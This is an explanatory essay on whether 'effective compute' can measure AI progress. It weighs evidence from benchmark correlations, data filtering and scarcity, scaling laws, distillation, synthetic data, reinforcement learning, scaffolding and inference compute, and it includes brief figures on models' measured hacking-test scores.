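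Moonshot measured the effect of cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills with an in-house test. The model gets a program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to break in. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The released version solved 81%, so it failed twice as often. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

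The released model still scored high on other tests. It reached 65.7% on Terminal-Bench by Moonshot's own measurement, and its rate of false claims on a stress test was 8.3%, down from Kimi K3's 23.4%. Even on CyberGym, a security test, it scored 95%, compared with Kimi K3's 58%. But Constantin and Maier give the uncut version's score only for the break-in test, so the cuts may have left the other scores unchanged, or they may have lowered the Terminal-Bench score by several points.

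The result partly supports the idea of a general factor. The uncut version scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and 48 points of that gain remained after Moonshot removed the security material, so most of the gain in hacking seems to have come from broader training. The other nine or ten points depended on that material. An estimate of effective compute based on ordinary coding scores could give both versions the same value, even though one is better at breaking into software.

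### Why benchmark scores rise together

The strongest evidence for a single multiplier is that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared eight benchmarks using models released since 2019 and found that all 28 pairs correlated positively.

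One number can therefore predict much of how a model scores on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension closely reproduced the results on 39 benchmarks. "Claudiness" is the main pattern left over, which is typical of Anthropic's Claude models. It hardly affects a rough ranking of models released years apart.

However, correlation doesn't show that the gains are equal. Suppose that software improves tenfold a year on mathematics and twofold a year on recall, and that each year's model beats the last on both. The two tests rank the models identically, so their rank correlation is 1. After four years, the gain is 10,000-fold on mathematics and 16-fold on recall.

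Over time, the developers of the models in these studies also used more compute and data and copied each other's methods, which raised most scores together. Children's height and vocabulary also rise together as they age, but a vocabulary course doesn't make a child taller. Likewise, a new method's effect on each task depends on what the method changes, and that effect can't be predicted from the correlation among earlier models' scores.

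Epoch AI points out that correlations are higher for benchmarks that cover long periods, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. A one-factor model can look very accurate for the same reason. If models span five years of steady progress and one factor explains 90% of the variation on a benchmark, the typical error still equals about half a year of progress, which could be as large as the effect of the method under study.

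The correlation can be much weaker among models at a similar general level. NIST, the US standards agency, published results for seven models that all scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge. Their scores on Cybench, a hacking test, ranged from 16.7% to 73.5%. Cybench scores had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with scores on the other hacking test, but only 0.2 to 0.6 with scores on the six tests of other skills. Seven models are too few for precise figures, but the pattern fits other evidence. In a joint US-British evaluation of Kimi K3, also published by NIST, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain the gap.

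Researchers don't agree on how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement to changes in the models tested and to overly narrow sets of benchmarks. New methods can change the number again, especially if developers use them to build specialized models. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field.

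## Can better or scarcer data be expressed as an amount of compute?

Gains differ between tasks partly because a model improves most at what its training text covers. Effective compute treats better data like a better algorithm, as part of the efficiency multiplier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead lists data as a third driver of progress, beside compute and algorithms. The distinction matters because a developer can run out of data. A better dataset saves a measurable amount of compute while text is plentiful, though the amount depends on the test and the size of the model, but extra compute may not make up for a shortage of text, however much is added.

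### Which test is fair to both datasets?

A model gets a lower loss when its training data more closely resembles the test text, as with the small GPT-3 model that trained on Wikipedia. If we matched models by loss, we would count that advantage as a large saving in compute, even if the model had improved at nothing else. Researchers therefore usually compare datasets by how well the resulting models do on tasks.

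The choice of tasks can also favour one dataset over another. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that developers increasingly choose data to suit the abilities they measure. Alibaba's Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks than Meta's older Llama 2, although he considers their architectures and training methods practically identical. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's data, which includes a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, so it would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those.

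The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better data, because Qwen3's dataset is also bigger and so took more compute to train on. Millidge says he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence. He does cite spending on training data, noting that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

Epoch AI finds his case partly persuasive, because algorithms alone seem unable to explain the measured rates of progress. At tenfold a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would amount to a million-fold gain, but the two designs don't look that different. However, some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

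Millidge proposed training an old and a new architecture on both an old and a new dataset, with compute held fixed, to see whether the new architecture or the new dataset helps more. He expected it to be the dataset.

### Old and new recipes on old and new text

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment very close to this one. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose an open training recipe and a public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The collections ran from OpenWebText, made up of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered crawl. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

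At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain, so Millidge would have won his bet, at least at this scale.

The researchers also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and collection at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They could explain 88% of the variance in scores by giving each recipe and each collection a fixed number of points and adding the two, so they concluded that gains from recipes and gains from collections are mostly independent. However, the compute gains don't multiply. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44, but changing both at once gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Points can add even when compute gains don't multiply, because the amount of compute equivalent to a point depends on how steep the scaling curve is at that score.

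They gave several reasons to doubt that data would matter as much for large models. A small model has little capacity, so developers must choose its training text carefully, whereas a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and frontier developers train on up to 100 times as much as the Chinchilla rule recommends, so they would have to reuse a small collection dozens of times. Finally, many changes to models were meant to stop large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, not to save compute in small runs.

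The choice of tests also affected the result. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the 2019 web pages, perhaps because its variety is of little use on multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The experiment left out synthetic data and expert-written examples, which are central to Millidge's argument, and the practice environments for reinforcement learning, which he also counts as data. It therefore supports his argument mainly on the filtering of web text.

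Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, had already compared datasets in controlled experiments with larger models. They set up a competition in which entrants select data from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and train a model on it using the same code and training recipe. The model's results on 53 tasks measure the quality of the data. With models of 7 billion parameters, changing only the data filter raised MMLU accuracy from 35% to 44%.

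A 7-billion-parameter model trained on their best dataset performed about as well across the 53 tasks as Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 6.6 times less compute. This comparison is less controlled than the one between filters. Meta wanted a small model because it costs less to run, so it trained on about 15 trillion tokens, far more text than makes the best use of training compute. Part of the 6.6 may therefore come from how Meta used its compute rather than from the quality of its data.

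### Filtering can help small runs and hurt large ones

Li and colleagues found that datasets ranked in nearly the same order at different scales, with a correlation of 0.84 between results at 2 × 10¹⁹ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. But at each scale they supplied about 57 times as much raw text as the model would read, so the experiments didn't require a trade-off between data quality and quantity.

With a fixed supply of text, the ranking of filtered and unfiltered data can reverse as compute grows. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of several sizes on the full sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text as many times as their compute allowed. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was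 low, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on it when given enough compute. Larger models could even benefit from extra documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because which words appear together still carries some information.

A filter's compute-equivalent gain can therefore start well above 1 and fall below 1 as training compute grows. For the full collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered data would beat one widely used filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite. They extrapolated this from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so the figure is very uncertain. Smaller collections can reach this point with much less compute. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), training on only the best tier of text began to hurt past about 10²¹ FLOP, apparently because the model had used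 up that text.

### The floor that compute cannot lower

Some developers may already be close to running short of data. The best dataset from Li's competition has 3.8 trillion tokens, but a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold.

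The standard scaling law shows what happens when data stops growing:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a corrected fit to DeepMind's experiments gives

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Suppose a developer has U tokens and reads each of them once. D can't rise above U, so extra compute can only make the model larger. This shrinks the middle term toward zero and leaves the last term unchanged. However much compute the developer uses, the loss stays above

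floor = E + B/U^β

With 100 billion tokens, the last term is 0.197 and the floor is 2.015. Suppose the developer finds another 100 billion tokens of the same quality. The table gives the compute that models trained on the original dataset would need to match models trained on the doubled one.

| Parameters | Loss with 200 billion tokens | Compute used (FLOP) | Compute needed with 100 billion tokens | Gain |
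|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 2.174 | 6 × 10²¹ | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 1.0 |
| 50 billion | 2.062 | 6 × 10²² | 2.0 × 10²³ | 3.3 |
| 200 billion | 2.027 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 40 |
| 500 billion | 2.012 | 6 × 10²³ | No amount is enough | None |

In the first row, the new text saves almost no compute, because a model with 10 billion parameters would do just as well on the old text for about the same amount. The gain then rises steeply and becomes infinite at about 400 billion parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.012, which is below the floor of the smaller dataset, so no amount of compute would reach that loss with the old data and the usual calculation has no answer.

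The exact turning point is uncertain because DeepMind's experiments went up to only about 16 billion parameters. But any formula with a separate data term has such a floor. Extra text, a cleaner dataset or a better training method has no finite compute equivalent if it takes the loss below the old floor.

### What is a second reading worth?

Developers can lower the floor by going through the same text more than once. Each pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model after one epoch on 178 billion different tokens. They described the declining value of repetition by replacing D with an effective amount of data:

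D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here R is the number of extra epochs and R* is a constant, which Muennighoff and colleagues estimated at about 15. Four epochs then count as 3.7 times the original text, and infinitely many count as only 16 times. In the example above, that 16-fold increase would lower the floor from 2.015 to 1.889, assuming the model could also grow without limit. They thought extra parameters would lose value in the same way, which would make the real floor higher.

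Their formula can't represent overfitting, in which a model learns its training text so closely that it gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for it to the scaling law. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × R × N/U

where P is a constant. It rises with the number of extra epochs and the size of the model, and falls with the amount of unique text. They tested a more detailed version by training the models that different laws recommended. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Muennighoff law called for 950 million parameters and seven epochs. The new law called for 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and that model had lower perplexity (17.7 against 19.3).

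*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) directly compared training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five epochs when the model saw up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it saw 300. Under the Muennighoff formula, the average doesn't fall to one half until about 25 epochs. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text, so the extra compute made the model worse.

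Under their fitted law, loss on 500 million unique tokens is lowest with 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Beyond that point, every way they considered of using more compute raises the loss. The order of the text also matters, and token and FLOP counts don't capture it. With the same number of repetitions, repeating each portion several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the repetitions out.

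### Better training can move the floor

These limits apply to a particular way of training, and a different one can do better with the same text. Kim and colleagues first trained on 200 million tokens with the standard recipe, and the lowest loss they reached by trying larger models and more epochs was 3.75. They then strengthened weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero and so discourages memorization. The best values were up to 30 times the usual one. With this and other settings retuned, a 300-million-parameter model reached 3.57, which is lower than the standard recipe had achieved at any size, so the compute-equivalent gain from better tuning was infinite by the usual definition.

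The same setting can be useless or harmful when text is plentiful. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay at ten times the usual strength cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%, but their law predicts that it helps only above a certain compute budget. Below that budget, its gain is less than 1. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticizes existing laws for keeping such settings fixed as models grow, which leads to the wrong recommended configurations.

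Kim and colleagues went further by averaging the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text, a method called ensembling. From their fitted curves, they predicted that loss would approach 3.43 for ever larger single models and 3.17 for ensembles of ever more, ever larger models. They reported the improvement in terms of data instead of compute, estimating that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble they trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to using 3.75 times as much text.

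A data multiplier may also be steadier than a compute multiplier in these conditions. In experiments with 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, loss fell with more data at nearly the same rate for every recipe, so the factor by which a better recipe reduces the text needed should stay roughly constant as datasets grow. Frontier datasets are thousands of times larger, and nobody has published a similar test at that size.

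### Who pays for the teacher?

Distillation, or training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, can make the student look very efficient if the teacher's compute is left out. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability and took 3% of the compute to train. DistilBERT needed BERT as its teacher, so training both took 103% as much compute as training BERT alone. Counting only the student's compute makes the gain seem more than 30-fold.

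Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, separate the bill into the student's training, the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the teacher's own training. With the usual approximations, the total is

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. Take an invented student with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and a teacher with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Suppose that an ordinary model of the student's size would need 500 billion tokens, or 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, to do as well as the student.

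| Costs included | Total compute (FLOP) | Gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 0.6 × 10²¹ | 5.0 |
| Student's training and teacher's predictions | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 1.2 |
| Student's training and teacher's training | 12.6 × 10²¹ | 0.24 |
| All three | 14.6 × 10²¹ | 0.21 |

The third row applies if the developer stores the teacher's predictions and reuses them for many students. If ten students shared the compute used to train the teacher, but the teacher generated separate predictions for each, the gain would be about 0.8.

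Busbridge and colleagues compared these ways of counting using a law fitted to experiments with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. Whenever they included the teacher's training, ordinary training gave a better student for the same total compute. If the teacher already existed, distillation was more efficient up to a certain amount of compute, which rose with the student's size, but ordinary training always caught up. Beyond some point, a stronger teacher could make the student worse.

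Which compute to count depends on the question. A company that can already use another developer's model has to supply only the first amount of compute, or the first two. It makes sense to leave out the teacher's training when estimating how soon that company could copy an existing ability. The developer with the best model has no stronger teacher to learn from, so a distillation gain of 5 doesn't mean that it could train its next flagship model with a fifth of the compute.

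### When synthetic data adds something new

Developers also use models to rewrite existing documents, for instance as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used 10²² FLOP to train a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture that was 32% rewritten text. The rewriter was SmolLM2, a small open model trained with about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The new model averaged 0.983 bits per byte, close to SmolLM2's 0.972 (lower is better), and it did better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 kinds of text. A model trained with the same amount of compute on only natural text scored 1.061.

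Roberts and colleagues included the compute used to write the new text, which, by their formula, is less than 2% of the compute used to train on the mixture. They left out the compute used to train the rewriter. Including it would raise the new model's total 12-fold, to slightly more than SmolLM2's.

The benefit also varied widely by type of text. Rewritten text lowered the loss on computer code from 1.106 to 0.694 bits per byte but made no real difference on C4, a large collection of web pages (0.827 and 0.828). SmolLM2 had trained on specialized code data that the natural text lacked, so the rewritten text probably included some information from that data. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from these losses would be very large for code and about 1 for C4.

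Synthetic data can still help without a stronger teacher. In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues allowed only 5 billion natural tokens and used a rewriter of the same size as the final model, trained on one pass through those tokens. They taught it the task with 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture with rewrites beat the best run on natural text alone. Training the rewriter took as much compute as one pass through the natural text, so including it would have added only about 4% to the largest budgets, which were equivalent to 24 passes.

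Kim and colleagues got a similar result from distillation. They trained eight models with 300 million parameters each on the same 200 million tokens, then used text from the ensemble, mixed with the original tokens, to train one new model of the same size. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size and a predicted limit of 3.43 for single models of any size. Busbridge and colleagues had mostly used fresh text, so their ordinary models could always improve by training on more of it. When the supply of text is fixed, the compute used for the teacher can produce an improvement that ordinary training may be unable to match with any amount of compute.

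## Can post-training and scaffolding be counted as extra training compute?

After pretraining, developers add post-training and scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to act in. Effective compute can include these additions only if some amount of extra pretraining would have brought the same improvement. Analysts can often estimate that amount, at least roughly. But reinforcement learning has a growing compute budget of its own, scaffolding can improve a model after its training ends, and some abilities seem unreachable with any amount of pretraining.

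### The estimates of 2023

Davidson and colleagues used the compute-equivalent gain to compare techniques applied after pretraining. They took results from the papers that introduced each technique, without running experiments of their own, and sorted the techniques into five categories.

| Category | Example | Gain | One-off cost (share of pretraining compute) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
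| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on some tests, less on others | None | 10× |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 in programming | None | 80× |
| Solution selection | A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
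| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in harder mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 answers to each problem, and a verifier, which was a copy fine-tuned to judge answers, picked one. Together they beat the 175-billion-parameter version, which had no verifier and had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Adding the verifier was therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by at least about 26.

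Where the papers offered no such pair of models, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In one study, a verifier that learned from human checks of every reasoning step scored about 8 percentage points higher than one that learned only from final answers. With the simpler verifier, 200 times the pretraining compute had raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. The 8 points are therefore worth about 8 times the compute (200^(8/20)).

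The straight-line assumption can produce very inaccurate estimates. It gave a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test for the cleaned scientific papers combined with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these results implausibly high. Their estimates for step-by-step reasoning were also too high, because the largest model in the comparison had trained on too little text for its size, so extra compute looked less useful than it was. A different set of models gave smaller gains.

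Epoch AI later summarized the usual gain from a single technique as 5- to 30-fold. The extra training typically took less than 1% of the pretraining compute. These figures describe models of the GPT-3 generation, tested on benchmarks that each technique's inventors had chosen. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from stacking techniques on the same task, so the gains can't be multiplied.

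None of this gives a yearly rate for post-training. Epoch AI finds too little public data on post-training compute to calculate one, and Anthropic's figure of threefold a year is an informal estimate.

### About tenfold from early reasoning models

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the idea to reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models. They found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely base model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the ratio was about 9. Across GPQA and two mathematics tests, the estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably taken less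 than 20% more training compute than their base models.

The gain depends heavily on the test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest reasoning, the gain was four times as large on a mock mathematics olympiad exam as on GPQA. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models did little better at writing fiction or guessing where someone took a photograph. Most benchmarks also emphasize checkable answers, so they overstate the benefit of reasoning training. Roughly half of the gain for the Claude models, on a logarithmic scale, came from longer reasoning per answer rather than the training itself.

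The pairs of models are partly guesses. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and the Claude estimate assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is simply 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The DeepSeek pair has a different problem. V3 had already trained on outputs from an early version of R1, so the gap between V3 and R1 leaves out whatever V3 learned from those outputs.

Epoch AI also warns that a very large gain can refer to a fictional training run, because there isn't enough text for it and synthetic text would probably change the scaling curve.

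### Reinforcement learning has its own curve

Early reasoning models used little extra compute for reinforcement learning, so it was easy to treat this training as a multiplier on pretraining. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute. But reinforcement learning compute grew quickly, rising more than tenfold at OpenAI from o1 to o3. Two tenfold increases from DeepSeek's level would bring it to almost four times the pretraining compute. An analyst who still left it out of training compute would be counting gains from extra hardware as software progress.

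Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how scores rise with this second budget. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems and fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved before. A is the limit that R approaches as C grows. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

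A method that lowers C_mid reaches every score with less compute, so its gain can be expressed as a ratio of compute. A method that raises the ceiling A has no such ratio for scores above the old ceiling. In one experiment, calculating the last layer with more precise numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Suppose, for illustration, that both versions start at 0.20, with C_mid at 2,000 GPU-hours and B at 2. The old version would need 1.2 times as much compute to match the more precise version's score after 1,000 GPU-hours, and 1.9 times as much to match its score after 3,000. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the more precise version scores 0.53, which the old version would not reach with any amount of compute.

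Some methods give worse results early in training and better results later. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but had a higher performance ceiling. Expressed as a multiplier on training compute, the gain from longer attempts was therefore below 1 early in training. It had no finite value late in training, because no amount of extra compute would bring the model with shorter attempts to the same performance.

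However, a ceiling depends on the whole training recipe. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined their best choices, removing the precision fix made little difference to the same 8-billion-parameter model, though it still hurt a larger one. Ceilings also varied by about 0.02 across three identical runs.

It is often unclear whether a run is approaching a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares Khatri's curve with a line that is straight in the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling below a perfect score. Both fit the observed part of training almost perfectly. Predictions were accurate up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics and were less reliable in coding and planning. At ten times the compute, one curve could give a finite gain where the other gave no finite gain, and the existing runs wouldn't show which was right.

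### What pretraining adds to reinforcement learning

If post-training were a true multiplier, the same reinforcement learning would multiply effective compute by the same factor for a weak base model as for a strong one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, by Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), tested how pretraining and post-training interact. They used chess because it let them train many small models and check every move. They pretrained models on human games and fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving. They then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every correct move.

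Their results fit the law

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref)

where N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the compute for reinforcement learning and C_ref a fixed reference amount. Lower pretraining loss went with a higher score after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. More pretraining text also increased g, so each tenfold increase in C_RL added more to the score.

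For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. The same total compute can therefore give different results depending on how it is divided, as with the split between parameters and tokens.

The experiment also bears on the dispute between Kaplan and Pachocki over pretraining loss. When the later training followed one recipe, as it did here, pretraining loss predicted the final result very well. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model, but nobody has published such a test at the scale of frontier models.

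### Improving a model after its training has ended

Scaffolding can change how well a model performs without changing its weights. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published by the benchmark's team in December 2025, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's standard scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold.

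That jump is hard to convert into compute. If CORE-Bench had a slope of 0.2 in the ECI formula (an invented figure), going from 42% to 78% would be a gain of about 8 ECI points. At the two Llama rates, the model's effective compute would have risen 3- to 10-fold after training ended. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% in the standard scaffold and almost 10 percentage points lower in Claude Code, so by the same conversion its effective compute would have fallen by a quarter to two-fifths. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code. If so, the gain comes from the combination of model and scaffold, and neither has its own multiplier.

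Other comparisons have also found large differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for xAI's Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, when xAI's scaffold replaced a public one. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on a test of general-assistant tasks. Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 points when attempts affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 when they were counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but at the harder level Opus depended on it more than Anthropic's two smaller models did.

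Mature coding scaffolds usually differ much less. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated runs with nothing changed to see how much scores vary by chance. On 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set, most differences were within 5 points, but OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

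METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) similarly found that Claude Code beat METR's simple default scaffold in 50.7% of resampled comparisons for Opus 4.5, about what chance would produce. OpenAI's Codex beat the default in only 14.5% of comparisons for GPT-5. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds and found that the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

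The largest jumps therefore seem to come from replacing a scaffold that suited the model badly. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That gain is closer to a repair than to an advance in AI. A developer can avoid most of this error by testing a model in several good scaffolds. But these tests cover only the scaffolds that exist at the time, so they can't set an upper limit on the gains from later ones.

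A scaffold can also supply information that the model never had. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave models with fixed weights an external memory of earlier attempts. When the memory recorded only whether each attempt had succeeded, the success rate was 1.6 times that of a baseline system that looked up documents but didn't learn. When the system also received the correct solution after each failure, the success rate was 2.6 times the baseline.

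An analyst could fix a model's effective compute at release, with a named scaffold, and accept that the figure will become too low. Updating the figure would keep it closer to what the model can do, but it would no longer describe the training run. The analyst also can't always treat the scaffold as a separate factor. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), new tools and control code raised a finished model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 52.2% to 54.2%, and training a model together with them brought larger gains.

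### Does every gain have an equivalent?

A defender of the single number can answer that the equivalence concerns only the result. If a small model with reinforcement learning scores as well as a large one without it, the ratio of their training compute is a fact about those two models, even though they reached the score differently. This argument works well when the large model exists, as it did for the verifier, or when a scaling curve covers the score.

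But some improvements have no equivalent in training compute. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for most agent scaffolds because a bare language model can't run code, browse the web or store memories, however much compute went into pretraining it. They suggested comparing one agent with another instead. That would produce a figure, but it would be measured against an older agent, so it couldn't simply be combined with gains measured against older base models.

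A starting score of zero creates a similar gap. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning raised one model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 60.1% to 64.8%, a gain that an analyst could place on a scaling curve. On Terminal-Bench 4, which had 66 tasks, the model's score rose from 0% to 7.6%. The zero shows only that the model was too weak for the test, not how much it had to improve. It also doesn't prove that more pretraining would have failed.

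Giving a model many attempts at a task before reinforcement learning is one way to find out whether post-training can be counted as extra training compute. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) adapts agent scaffolds so that base models can use them, and measures whether at least one of several attempts succeeds. If a base model sometimes completes a task, post-training may only be making an existing ability reliable, and a larger base model might have become reliable too.

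In chess, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured on easy puzzles. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move. The share of puzzles solved in a single attempt rose substantially. For all but the smallest models, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed, and more pretraining often raised it further than the same compute used for reinforcement learning. An analyst would therefore credit reinforcement learning with a large gain if they matched these models on one attempt, but almost none if they matched them on 16. The case against converting gains into equivalent training compute is therefore strongest for tools, memory and new information, and weaker for reasoning, where the base model may already find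 the answer some of the time.

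## What happens to the index when a model can spend more compute on each answer?

A model that gets 16 attempts at a puzzle uses about 16 times as much compute as a model that gets one. This extra inference compute, the compute used to run a model, can raise the score without any change to the model. Effective compute describes a training run and has no separate term for inference compute. An analyst can ignore inference compute, which makes gains from longer answers look like better software, or convert it into training compute at a rate that varies with the task and the compute budget.

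### Four ways to spend it

The most familiar way to use more compute for an answer is a long chain of reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and ten times that to write 10,000.

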